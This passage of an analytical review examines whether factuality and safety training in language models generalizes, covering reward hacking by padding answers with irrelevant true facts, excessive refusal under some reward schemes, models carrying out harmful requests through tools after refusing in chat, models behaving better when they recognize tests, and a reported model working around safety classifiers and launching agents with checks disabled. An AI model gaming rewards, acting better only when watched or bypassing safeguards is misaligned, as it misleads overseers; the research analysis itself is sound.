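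| MMStar, general visual ability | 67.2 | 67.7 | 2% |

FINER counts as an optimized benchmark because the training questions closely imitate it. One of the five templates for those questions has the same wording as the benchmark, so part of the 24-point gain may come from familiarity with the format. The eight outside hallucination benchmarks have different formats, and the gains there are smaller but consistent, with scores improving in 30 of 32 cases across four models. These cases aren't independent, since the models share training data and one benchmark is a corrected version of another. Xiao and colleagues also set a separate limit on training for each model after seeing that too much could hurt other results, so the outside benchmarks may have influenced those limits.

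Caution doesn't explain the gains well. Average scores on six general benchmarks rose for all four models. When the largest model described pictures, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 57.6 to 54.4 percent, while coverage barely changed, from 68.6 to 68.7 percent. Two other models showed the same pattern, and the researchers give no figures for the fourth. These improvements are small, but they are the kind that Fazli and colleagues looked for and seldom found.

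One variant of the training shows how such checks can expose a failure. When the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter InternVL model to imitate correct answers, using only false questions, its score on one part of FINER rose from 25.5 to 38.7. But its accuracy on a benchmark for judging whether objects are present fell from 91.5 to 69.1 percent.

The property that improved seems narrower than "hallucination". HaloQuest divides its questions into those with a false premise, those the picture has too little information to answer, and those that are only visually difficult. The largest model's scores rose by 9.2 and 6.7 points on the first two types and didn't change on the third. The other three models also improved on the first two and didn't improve on the third. This supports the claim that the models got better at challenging bad questions, but not that they see better. The study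 had no control model with the same amount of unrelated training.

### Unanswerable mathematics and factual questions

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) does have such a control. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. When only correct solutions to mathematics problems are rewarded, saying that a problem can't be solved earns nothing. One model refused 30 percent of unanswerable word problems before such training and 8 percent afterward.

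The researchers then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded the model for answering these with "I don't know". They compared this with the same training on ordinary problems alone. On a set of 1,032 factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1 percent of the time after ordinary training and 94 percent after training that included unanswerable problems. Llama 3.1 8B went from 1 to 70 percent. A small model specialized in mathematics improved much less, from 16 to 35 percent.

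This is transfer to a new subject, but it doesn't show that the models got better at answering factual questions. Every question in the factual test was unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The researchers also tested answerable mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5-7B mostly kept its accuracy, so it hadn't begun to refuse everything in mathematics. It scored 88 percent instead of 90 on grade-school problems, the same 70 percent on a harder set, and 47 percent instead of 55 on a competition with 40 problems. We don't know whether it refused ordinary factual questions, which the researchers could have found out by including a few hundred answerable ones.

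The scoring rule may also have inflated the gain. It counted a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in a box. A model that explained in its own words why a question had no answer got no credit, and the training taught the required format as well as the refusal itself. Lyu found the same kind of method effect with boxed answers.

The share of unanswerable problems also moves a model along the curve. When Song and colleagues raised it from 10 to 50 percent, Qwen2.5-7B's average refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from about 80 to 95 percent. At 50 percent, its average accuracy on answerable problems was about 45 percent, compared with 55 percent with no unanswerable problems.

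### Rewarding abstention less than a right answer

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions that have answers the model doesn't know, rather than unanswerable questions. Like KnowRL and several other methods, it uses reinforcement learning to make written answers more factual. The model earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises its expected score only when it has a better than even chance of being right.

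They trained two models on questions from one benchmark, CRAG, and tested them on three others. They also trained versions that got −1 for abstaining, and so had no reason to abstain. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama 3.1 8B when it could consult retrieved documents. Nearly all the remaining answers are abstentions.

| Benchmark | Original, right / wrong | No credit for abstaining, right / wrong | TruthRL, right / wrong |
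|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (optimized) | 48.8 / 43.5 | 60.3 / 39.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 |
| NaturalQuestions | 44.9 / 50.7 | 59.5 / 40.5 | 53.7 / 24.9 |
| HotpotQA | 44.6 / 49.0 | 62.9 / 37.0 | 52.3 / 14.9 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 / 73.0 | 26.1 / 73.7 | 15.0 / 15.9 |

TruthRL produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the original model, both on the benchmark used in training and on three held-out ones. Abstention alone can't explain this, because withholding answers never adds right ones. The result is therefore better than any point on the original model's curve.

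But the middle column shows that ordinary training on the same questions raised the number of right answers even more. A stricter comparison would discard that model's least confident answers first. Assuming normal distributions as before, it would then match TruthRL on the held-out benchmarks if its confidence had a discrimination of about 0.75 to 0.80, which is ordinary by Yona and colleagues' account. On CRAG it would need about 0.87. TruthRL may therefore have trained the model to abstain when its existing confidence was low, without making that confidence more accurate on new questions. That is still useful, because nobody has to set a confidence threshold. However, training without credit for abstaining may make a model's confidence less accurate, in which case TruthRL would be ahead.

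The main score that Wei and colleagues report, right answers minus wrong ones, can hide excessive caution. A model that refuses everything scores zero, which is better than many of the original models scored. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MuSiQue rose from −68.8 to −1.7 because its wrong answers fell from 76.7 to 5.3 percent, even though its right answers also fell, from 7.9 to 3.6 percent. TruthRL abstained on 84.5 percent of the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, but a test made up of such questions can't reveal unnecessary abstention.

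Changing the reward for abstention traces part of the curve directly. These results are for Llama on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again reduced errors by only 3.6 points, while right answers fell by 6.1 points. The best setting depends on how harmful an error is, and a medical service might reasonably choose the highest reward.

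To check for damage elsewhere, the researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With TruthRL, accuracy rose from 83.0 to 84.6 percent, and the model abstained on only 2.7 percent of problems. R-Tuning is an older method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in repeated attempts. With R-Tuning, the model abstained on 91.3 percent of the GSM8K problems and got 2.4 percent right, although the method had looked like a clear improvement on CRAG, with 10 points fewer wrong answers and almost no loss of right ones.

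## Factuality training: five methods retested on one benchmark set

The designers of TruthRL, FINER and most other methods tested them on models and benchmarks they chose themselves. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) carried out the first independent reproduction of five factuality training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They repeated each method in its original setup as closely as they could, then applied all five to one model and ran the same four tests on each result. None of the published results reproduced in full, and no method clearly beat the model without this training on the common tests. Some of these failures point to faults in the methods or their scoring, while others come from the reproduction itself.

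### The five training signals

Three of the methods score long answers by breaking them into claims. A language model extracts statements such as "She was born in 1944" and compares each one with documents from a search. If an answer makes T claims and the documents support S of them, its precision is S/T. An answer whose only claim is supported has perfect precision, so researchers often combine precision with a form of recall, S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

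| Method | What the training favors |
|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher precision on factual requests, and answers that follow instructions better on other requests |
| FactAlign | Answers with F1 above the model's own average, and single sentences that the evidence supports |
| KnowRL | Right short answers (+2) over refusals (+1) over wrong answers (−1), with partial credit for true statements in the reasoning |
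| FactGRPO | Long answers with a high share of supported claims, plus terms for detail and relevance |
| FAITH | Right short answers, with a note in the prompt estimating whether the model knows the answer |

FLAME and FactAlign train the model on answers collected before each round. The other three methods use reinforcement learning, which scores new answers as the model changes.

### Results in the original setups

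Amatya and colleagues count FLAME's factuality gain as reproduced because their 70-billion-parameter version scored 54.2 on biographies, above the published 47.9. But every version of the model scored higher in their setup, including those without factuality training. FLAME beat the ordinary training pipeline by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper, and beat ordinary fine-tuning alone by 0.3 points, compared with 3.2.

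FLAME also claimed that its training didn't make the model less helpful. In the reproduction, a grading model rated FLAME's answers higher than the ordinary pipeline's only 38 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent in the original paper. The researchers had to substitute other reward models because the originals were never released, and they also used a newer grader, so they can't tell which change mattered.

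FactAlign gave the best positive result. The model its designers released scored 2.7 F1 points above its untrained base on 190 prompts (interval 1.3 to 4.2). Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4, so the model didn't improve its score by saying less. The gain also held when Wikipedia replaced web search as the source of evidence, although this was still the same kind of score that had guided the training. When Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model with FactAlign themselves, F1 fell by 2.6 points. They had left out the general-purpose training data, and FactAlign's designers had also seen a small fall without it, so this failure applies to the reproduction and not to the full method.

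For FAITH, reinforcement learning added 0.3 points of precision in the retest, compared with 1.2 in the matching published test. The complete published system gained about 10 points, but most of that gain came from a last stage that corrects answers using Wikipedia passages. Amatya and colleagues omitted that stage because its data wasn't available in time.

Another problem with *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does seem to lie in the method. The training is meant to make a model refuse questions it doesn't know the answer to, but the trained model almost never refused, even though the system classified 17 to 56 percent of the questions as unknown to it. The reward gives 1 point for a right answer, plus a bonus or penalty that depends on how well the model seems to know the answer. As the formula is written in the paper, the bonus or penalty is the same for every response to a given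 question, so it can't favor refusing over guessing.

### How refusals raised KnowRL's score

KnowRL's designers released a trained model, so testing it required no retraining. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, reported that training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 1.92 to 4.56 percent. Amatya and colleagues found a rise from 2.00 to 5.71 percent, so the gain reproduced. But the score leaves refusals out of the denominator:

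accuracy = right answers / (questions − refusals)

Of 500 questions, the original model refused 51 and got 9 of the other 449 right, which is 2.00 percent. The trained model refused 465 and got 2 of the other 35 right, which is 5.71 percent. Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, which some users would welcome, but right answers fell too. A random sample of 35 of the original model's answers would include at least two right ones about 15 percent of the time, so these results are hardly any evidence that the model learned which questions to refuse.

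Heavy refusal is unsurprising given the reward. Ignoring partial credit, an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, while a refusal scores 1. Refusing therefore scores higher whenever p is below two thirds, and this model is right about 2 percent of the time on SimpleQA. However, the first version of the KnowRL paper describes a reward without credit for refusing, and when Amatya and colleagues followed the full recipe, refusals during training stayed near 0.2 percent. Refusals rose above 96 percent when they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the initial fine-tuning. They couldn't find out how the released model had been trained.

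A later version of the paper reports errors and refusals separately. For one of its two main models, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 59.5 to 40.2 percent, and right answers fell from 4.8 to 3.2 percent. Accuracy on attempted questions hardly changed, from 7.5 to 7.3 percent, as would happen if the model refused questions at random. The other model's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 4.9 to 5.5 percent. KnowRL mostly moved these models along the curve of errors against usefulness.

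### One model, four tests

To compare the methods, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each one and tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions. GPT-4o graded the answers. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, and the remaining responses are abstentions.

| Method | SimpleQA, right / wrong | TruthfulQA, right / wrong |
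|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 / 15.4 | 41.6 / 47.6 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 | 42.4 / 46.8 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 | 43.5 / 45.4 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 | 40.3 / 47.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 | 23.1 / 40.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 | 17.0 / 80.1 |

None of the gains in correct answers is statistically significant, but small gains remain possible. If 15 percent of the TruthfulQA answers changed, the confidence interval for FactAlign's 1.9-point gain would run from about −1 to 5 points.

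Counting only right answers also gives no credit for useful abstention. On SimpleQA, FLAME produced 37 fewer wrong answers than the untrained model and only 2 fewer right ones. Discarding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 7 right ones. The difference between 2 and 7 could easily be chance, and the untrained model might do as well if it withheld its least confident answers, but the result is better than the unchanged accuracy suggests.

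The long tests were about 490 biography requests and 250 other factual requests, called Alpaca-Fact. A program called VeriScore extracted the claims and checked them against web search results. A language model also removed claims that didn't address the request, and the F1 columns count only the remaining claims.

| Method | Biographies: claims per answer | Precision | F1, relevant claims | Alpaca-Fact: claims per answer | Precision | F1, relevant claims |
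|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 29.4 | 61.8% | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 26.6 | 62.1% | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 28.1 | 59.8% | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 0.291 | 33.1 | 58.2% | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 0.342 | 25.4 | 62.4% | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.036 | 0.1 | 10.1% | 0.012 |

Two results are significantly better than the untrained model's, both on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. One is FAITH's precision of 37.2 percent, compared with 28.3 percent for the untrained model. This gain is an artifact, because FAITH's answers were only a few words long and made less than one claim on average.

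FactGRPO's F1 score rose from 0.325 to 0.342. This small gain was significant with K at 20, the value the researchers had set, but not with K at 23. When they checked all the biography claims against Wikipedia instead of the web, FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the untrained model's. FactGRPO may therefore have improved slightly on the untrained model, but the evidence depends on the scoring method.

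### Which failures belong to the reproduction

FAITH's collapse on long answers is little evidence against its designers' claims, because Dong and colleagues define the task as giving short answers and train on reference answers of a few words. In the reproduction, biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3 during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. Amatya and colleagues defend the long tests by arguing that the FAITH paper presents it as a general method. This is a fair objection to the paper's wording, but a developer who wanted short answers would learn more from the short tests.

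The common comparison wasn't a fair test of FLAME either. FLAME's main idea is to train a model on its own answers to factual requests, because other texts may teach it to state things it doesn't know. But in this comparison, the supervised training data came from Llama 2 70B and from people. By FLAME's own measure of factuality, adjusted for length, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one. Since the training didn't improve factuality on that measure, its lack of transfer is unsurprising.

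For FactGRPO, the researchers ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning instead of about 3,700, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. The reward stayed almost flat. They acknowledge that a run with about a tenth of the published training is not a test of the method.

But the short run can't explain the whole difference between the studies. In the original paper, supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision by about 10 points on both biographies and Alpaca-Fact. In the reproduction, fine-tuning on the same released examples changed precision by 0.2 points or less. Scoring may account for some of this gap, since the same untrained model had a precision of 26 percent on biographies in one study and 35 percent in the other.

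The supervised stage also explains FactGRPO's large loss on TruthfulQA, where accuracy had already fallen to 23.6 percent before reinforcement learning. In every method with a separate supervised stage, later training changed accuracy on the short tests by at most 0.7 points. Amatya and colleagues conclude that it matters little whether a method uses reinforcement learning or previously collected answers. But the training was short and each method was run only once, so the evidence for a general conclusion is weak.

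### How irrelevant facts raise FactGRPO's reward

The fault in FactGRPO's reward doesn't depend on the reproduction, because it follows from the formula:

reward = S / (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × relevance

The relevance term is 1 if a grading model prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1 for their main model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

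| Answer | Supported claims / all claims | S / (1 + T) | Relevance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biography | 6 / 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| The same biography plus 10 true facts about gardening | 16 / 20 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Only 14 true facts about gardening | 14 / 14 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| "I don't know this person" | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The padded biography scores higher than the plain one even though it loses the whole relevance bonus, and the answer that contains nothing about the person scores highest. Adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term whenever the claim's chance of being supported is greater than the current value of S / (1 + T). For the plain biography, that threshold is 55 percent, and common knowledge about gardening is much more likely than that to be supported. The detail term strengthens the incentive to pad, since with λ at 0.1 it would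 add 0.19 to the plain biography's score and 0.28 to the padded one's.

A model in the reproduction did almost exactly this when asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information, described what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 on the first term. The researchers had left the relevance term out of that run by mistake, but the results hardly changed when they repeated the training with it.

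However, it is less clear that the training taught the model to pad. About 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies contained a true but irrelevant claim, at the low end of the 36 to 46 percent range for methods that wrote long answers. The formula rewards padding, but 400 steps may have been too few for the model to learn to pad.

Chen and colleagues had noticed the loophole themselves. Early in their work, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said little about him but gave many correct facts about immigration law. So they added the relevance term and tested its effect. The table gives averages over six long-answer benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the untrained model's.

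| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail raised both scores well above the untrained model's, but the answers became much less useful. A developer who took the two gains as confirmation of each other would have picked the worst model in the table. Adding relevance to the precision reward raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points, so the relevance term was effective in a full-length run.

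Padding answers with true claims can't explain the whole published gain either, because padding doesn't remove false claims, and the main model's unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. The model must have dropped false claims, though it may have replaced some with safe generalities. Removing irrelevant claims from this model's answers, as Amatya and colleagues did with their own model's answers, would show how much of the gain remains.

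Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both the reward and the final scores on all six benchmarks, although with different language models inside it. No people checked the answers. The 65 percent win rate on one benchmark, LongFact, also raised the average considerably. On Factory-Hard, where precision rose the most, from 22 to 55 percent, the win rate was 47 percent.

A reward that gives no extra credit for more true claims would remove the incentive to pad. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a method with such a reward, which checks a response against retrieved documents and penalizes it for any contradiction. But the safest response under this rule is a very short one. The paper uses both this method and FactGRPO's as points of comparison.

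### Why the measuring tools disagree

Even a good reward depends on measuring S and T reliably. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had, and VeriScore treats a true claim without evidence the same as a false one. Changing K alone moved F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10 percent when answers without claims counted as zero and 78 percent when those answers were excluded.

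Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. Where their labels matched, they agreed with 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections. They also agreed with the relevance filter on 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed. VeriScore therefore probably understates precision, and the filter overstates padding.

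*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of hallucination metric, including word overlap, similarity of meaning, trained classifiers and a GPT-4 grader. It used answers generated by 37 models for two datasets and existing answers with human labels for two more. Most of the metrics correlated weakly or not at all with each other. On some of the data, a factual-consistency metric correlated negatively with the GPT-4 grader.

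Where the metrics did agree, it was partly because most answers were hallucinated. In one set of 2,950 answers, people had judged 83 percent to be hallucinated. The researchers set the consistency metric's cutoff to match the human labels as well as possible, and it then labeled every answer but one as a hallucination. This made it right 83 percent of the time, as often as the GPT-4 grader, even though it barely distinguished hallucinated answers from the rest. Such a metric will agree with any accurate one as long as most answers are bad, but the agreement will disappear if training makes most answers good.

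The same behavior can also score well on one metric and poorly on another. The Gemma models in the study often declined to answer, which earned them poor scores for similarity to reference answers but good scores from the GPT-4 grader and a trained classifier. A developer who made a model more cautious could report progress or harm, depending on the metric. The study covers older models and only question answering and dialogue, but similar metrics are still in use.

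Word-overlap measures can mark a correct answer wrong because it is long. ROUGE, a common measure, scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, and researchers often count answers scoring below 0.3 as hallucinations. Suppose the reference is a two-word name, and the model gives that name in a correct 20-word sentence. Only 2 of the 20 words match, so precision is 0.1 and recall is 1. The score is 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.18, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination.

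*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE and a grading model with human labels on 200 answers. Of the answers ROUGE marked wrong, people judged only 40 percent to be wrong, compared with 74 percent of those the grading model marked wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the grading model disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers.

The same study shows how this error spreads to other metrics. It tests hallucination detectors, which try to predict wrong answers without a reference. One detector uses the probability the model assigns to its own words. When the study used ROUGE to label which answers were wrong, this detector had a discrimination score of 0.85 on one dataset. When it used the grading model instead, the score was 0.58, not much better than chance. The paper calls this a fall of 45.9 percent, but it divides by the lower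 score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual, gives 31 percent. Some detectors did slightly better with the grading model's labels.

Answer length explains much of the misleading agreement. Long answers get low ROUGE scores, and several detectors respond strongly to length. Repeating the sentences in the answers four times raised one detector's discrimination under ROUGE from 0.85 to 0.96 without adding any information. Average length was a competitive detector. For one of the two models tested, it predicted wrong answers better than four of the five established methods, even when the grading model supplied the labels.

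### When several metrics agree

Like benchmarks, metrics can agree because they share a method effect. To make agreement informative, a developer should choose metrics that a rival explanation would not improve together. For example, the developer can report right answers alongside errors, because a model that has only become more cautious may make fewer errors but should also give fewer right answers. To check for padding, the developer can report precision alongside F1 on relevant claims, because irrelevant facts may raise precision but should not raise that F1 score.

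KnowRL's first published results look different by this standard. The model with the SimpleQA gain also scored higher on all three hallucination benchmarks. Ren and colleagues also tested a version with the same initial fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct format.

| Version | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.05 | 1.92 | 11.17 |
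| Fine-tuning, then reward for format only | 36.84 | 3.73 | 14.37 |
| Fine-tuning, then full KnowRL reward | 38.19 | 4.56 | 13.90 |

About 70 percent of the gain on TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, and all of it on Chinese SimpleQA, appeared without any reward for factuality. The TruthfulQA score came from BLEU, another measure of word overlap, and the SimpleQA score left out refusals. Fine-tuning on correct answers may have made the model somewhat more factual, but the agreement between the three benchmarks is very weak evidence that the factuality reward did.

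## Safety training: where the gains held and where they did not

Safety training is harder to check than factuality training. Factuality tests examine the text users receive, but many models now also act through software tools. A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has the tools to do so, and it may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested.

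### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared what five open models refuse in chat with what they do when they have tools. They wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and supplied tools for tasks such as wiring money, retrieving patient records and changing grades. Each model received 384 matched sets of prompts, with three versions of the request in each set: plain chat, tools available, and tools available with added pressure to comply. The researchers used another model to judge whether each chat answer was a refusal, and 20 fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those made without a required approval.

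The table covers the version with tools but no extra pressure. The last column follows from the published totals.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on those requests | Unsafe calls on the other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

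A refusal in chat partly predicts what a model will do with tools. Every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat than on requests it had accepted, and Llama and Gemma made about half as many. But chat refusal rates are a poor way to choose between models. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but with tools Qwen was more than twice as likely to carry out a request it had refused. Extra pressure raised this rate for Qwen and Mistral and made little difference to the others.

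Command-R's low rate of unsafe tool calls isn't good evidence of safety. It called a tool on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama, so its low unsafe rate could simply reflect calling tools less often in general.

The design leaves some doubt about the cause of the gap. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts in the tool versions mentioned the tools, so the wording changed along with the model's ability to act. Models also answer inconsistently without tools. The benchmark has two wordings of each request, so comparing a model's chat answers to them would show how much of the gap is ordinary inconsistency. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) reduced the gap in every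 model, from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen.

The researchers also looked for a pattern of activity inside the models that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. With tools available, this signal was weaker in four of the five models, and a weak signal predicted an unsafe call with discrimination of 0.76 to 0.86. Restoring the signal to its chat level eliminated 13 to 34 percent of the unsafe calls in four models and 90 percent in Gemma, in most cases because the model stopped calling a tool. At least 80 percent of the remaining calls were still unsafe, so the signal seems to control whether a model acts, not how safely it acts. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models with tools still recognize harmful requests but refuse them less reliably. Much of the change appears as soon as a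 tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

These studies compare two settings in finished models, but a before-and-after comparison needs a training experiment. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small one that fine-tuned several models on written refusals and then counted their tool calls on different harmful requests. In three combinations of model and training recipe, harmful calls fell and the models kept the harmless behavior that was tested. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of tool calls on harmless requests fell to 80.7 percent. Two other models stopped using tools for harmless requests altogether, and another got stuck repeating fragments of tool calls. A developer who counted only harmful calls could have recorded some of these failures as successes. Each combination had only one training run, so the experiment shows that refusal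 training in chat can transfer to tool use, but not how often it does.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misbehavior from chat-like tests but not from agentic tasks. Training on agentic tasks as well does not guarantee safety, because bad habits can generalize as well as good ones. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on tasks in which breaking a rule increased the reward, although a model could also finish the task within the rules. Both the safe behavior and the violations that models learned there carried over to new tasks, new wording and changes in what the model had permission to do. Violations that increased the reward could become frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data.

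### When the model can tell it is being tested

Adding agentic tests to chat tests doesn't help if the model recognizes both. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 percent of the scenarios that it recognizes as tests and in 30 percent of the others. Its overall rate is

violations = share recognized × 5% + share not recognized × 30%

Suppose a model breaks a rule 30 percent of the time when it does not recognize a test and 5 percent of the time when it does. If it recognizes 20 percent of the test scenarios before training, it breaks the rule in 25 percent of them overall. If training changes only its ability to recognize tests, raising that share to 60 percent, the violation rate falls to 15 percent. Benchmarks with different subjects, formats and scoring rules could all show this improvement, and so could held-out ones, because the model can recognize any of them as tests. In ordinary use,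 the model would still break the rule 30 percent of the time.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model improved on its predecessor on most measures of alignment, with markedly less hallucination and sycophancy. It also said significantly more often that it was being tested, and its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic found that this awareness has had only modest effects on behavior so far. The card therefore gives reason to doubt the exact size of the improvement, but no evidence that the model failed to improve.

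In other cases, the doubt was enough to set results aside. Anthropic said it did not publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, made up of many variants of three extreme scenarios, because the model often wrote in all three that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model for a similar reason.

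Counting such remarks misses awareness that a model doesn't express, which Anthropic also reports for Claude Mythos 5. Heidari and colleagues compared internal and expressed awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it it was talking to an evaluator, and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity. At the best layer of each model, this difference separated real conversations from MASK questions with discrimination above 0.7. Yet when the models answered 1,000 MASK prompts, at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. The internal signal also hardly predicted which responses would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

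A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognized one. But the internal signal doesn't prove recognition, because it may partly track differences in subject and style between MASK questions and real conversations. Discrimination of 0.7 is also modest, particularly for the best of many layers, and a model can carry information about its situation without using it.

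Training can change how often a model's responses mention tests. In the larger of two Olmo 3 models, the share of responses with any sign of test awareness rose from 0.9 percent in the base model to 3.4 percent after instruction tuning and 6.1 percent in the final reasoning model. In the smaller model, it rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent and then fell slightly. As one of the controls in the plan, a developer should therefore measure test awareness both before and after safety training.

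It may not be possible to remove the most recognizable scenarios. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counted how often a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing unprompted and found no clear pattern across activities and motivations. Comparing recognized with unrecognized scenarios isn't reliable because the two groups may differ in other ways, as with the robot tests in *SayDo*.

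A better experiment keeps the scenarios the same and reduces the model's awareness that it is being tested. Researchers can do this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity, or subtracting one, while it writes. Several secondhand accounts describe such tests by Anthropic. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally misbehaved in none of the tests in one set, but did so in 8 percent when researchers steered against awareness. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case* reports that the largest increases in Claude Opus 4.6 were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same increases in that model but only limited effects on deception, power seeking and self-preservation. If that pattern is general, test recognition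 inflates scores for resisting misuse more than scores for honesty.

According to the account of Sonnet 4.5, the model was feigning good behavior to pass the audit. An increase from 0 to 8 percent doesn't establish that motive, because a model may be more careful when a situation looks contrived. Steering can also disturb behavior unrelated to awareness, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of equally strong steering in a random direction.

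To support a claim of improvement, both the old and new models need to be tested under steering. Suppose the old model misbehaved in 25 percent of scenarios normally and 30 percent under steering, while the new one went from 0 to 8 percent. The improvement would shrink only from 25 points to 22. If the old model had misbehaved in only 9 percent of scenarios under steering, the improvement would shrink to 1 point. Researchers can't distinguish between these cases by steering only the new model.

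Records of real use avoid the problem because they don't depend on a convincing simulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely starting other agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored completions. This figure is useful for a claim about how the model behaves in real use, but it counts only the cases the monitor detected. To show a change, a developer would have to run the same monitor on both of the models being compared while they did similar work.

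### Behavior suppressed and behavior removed

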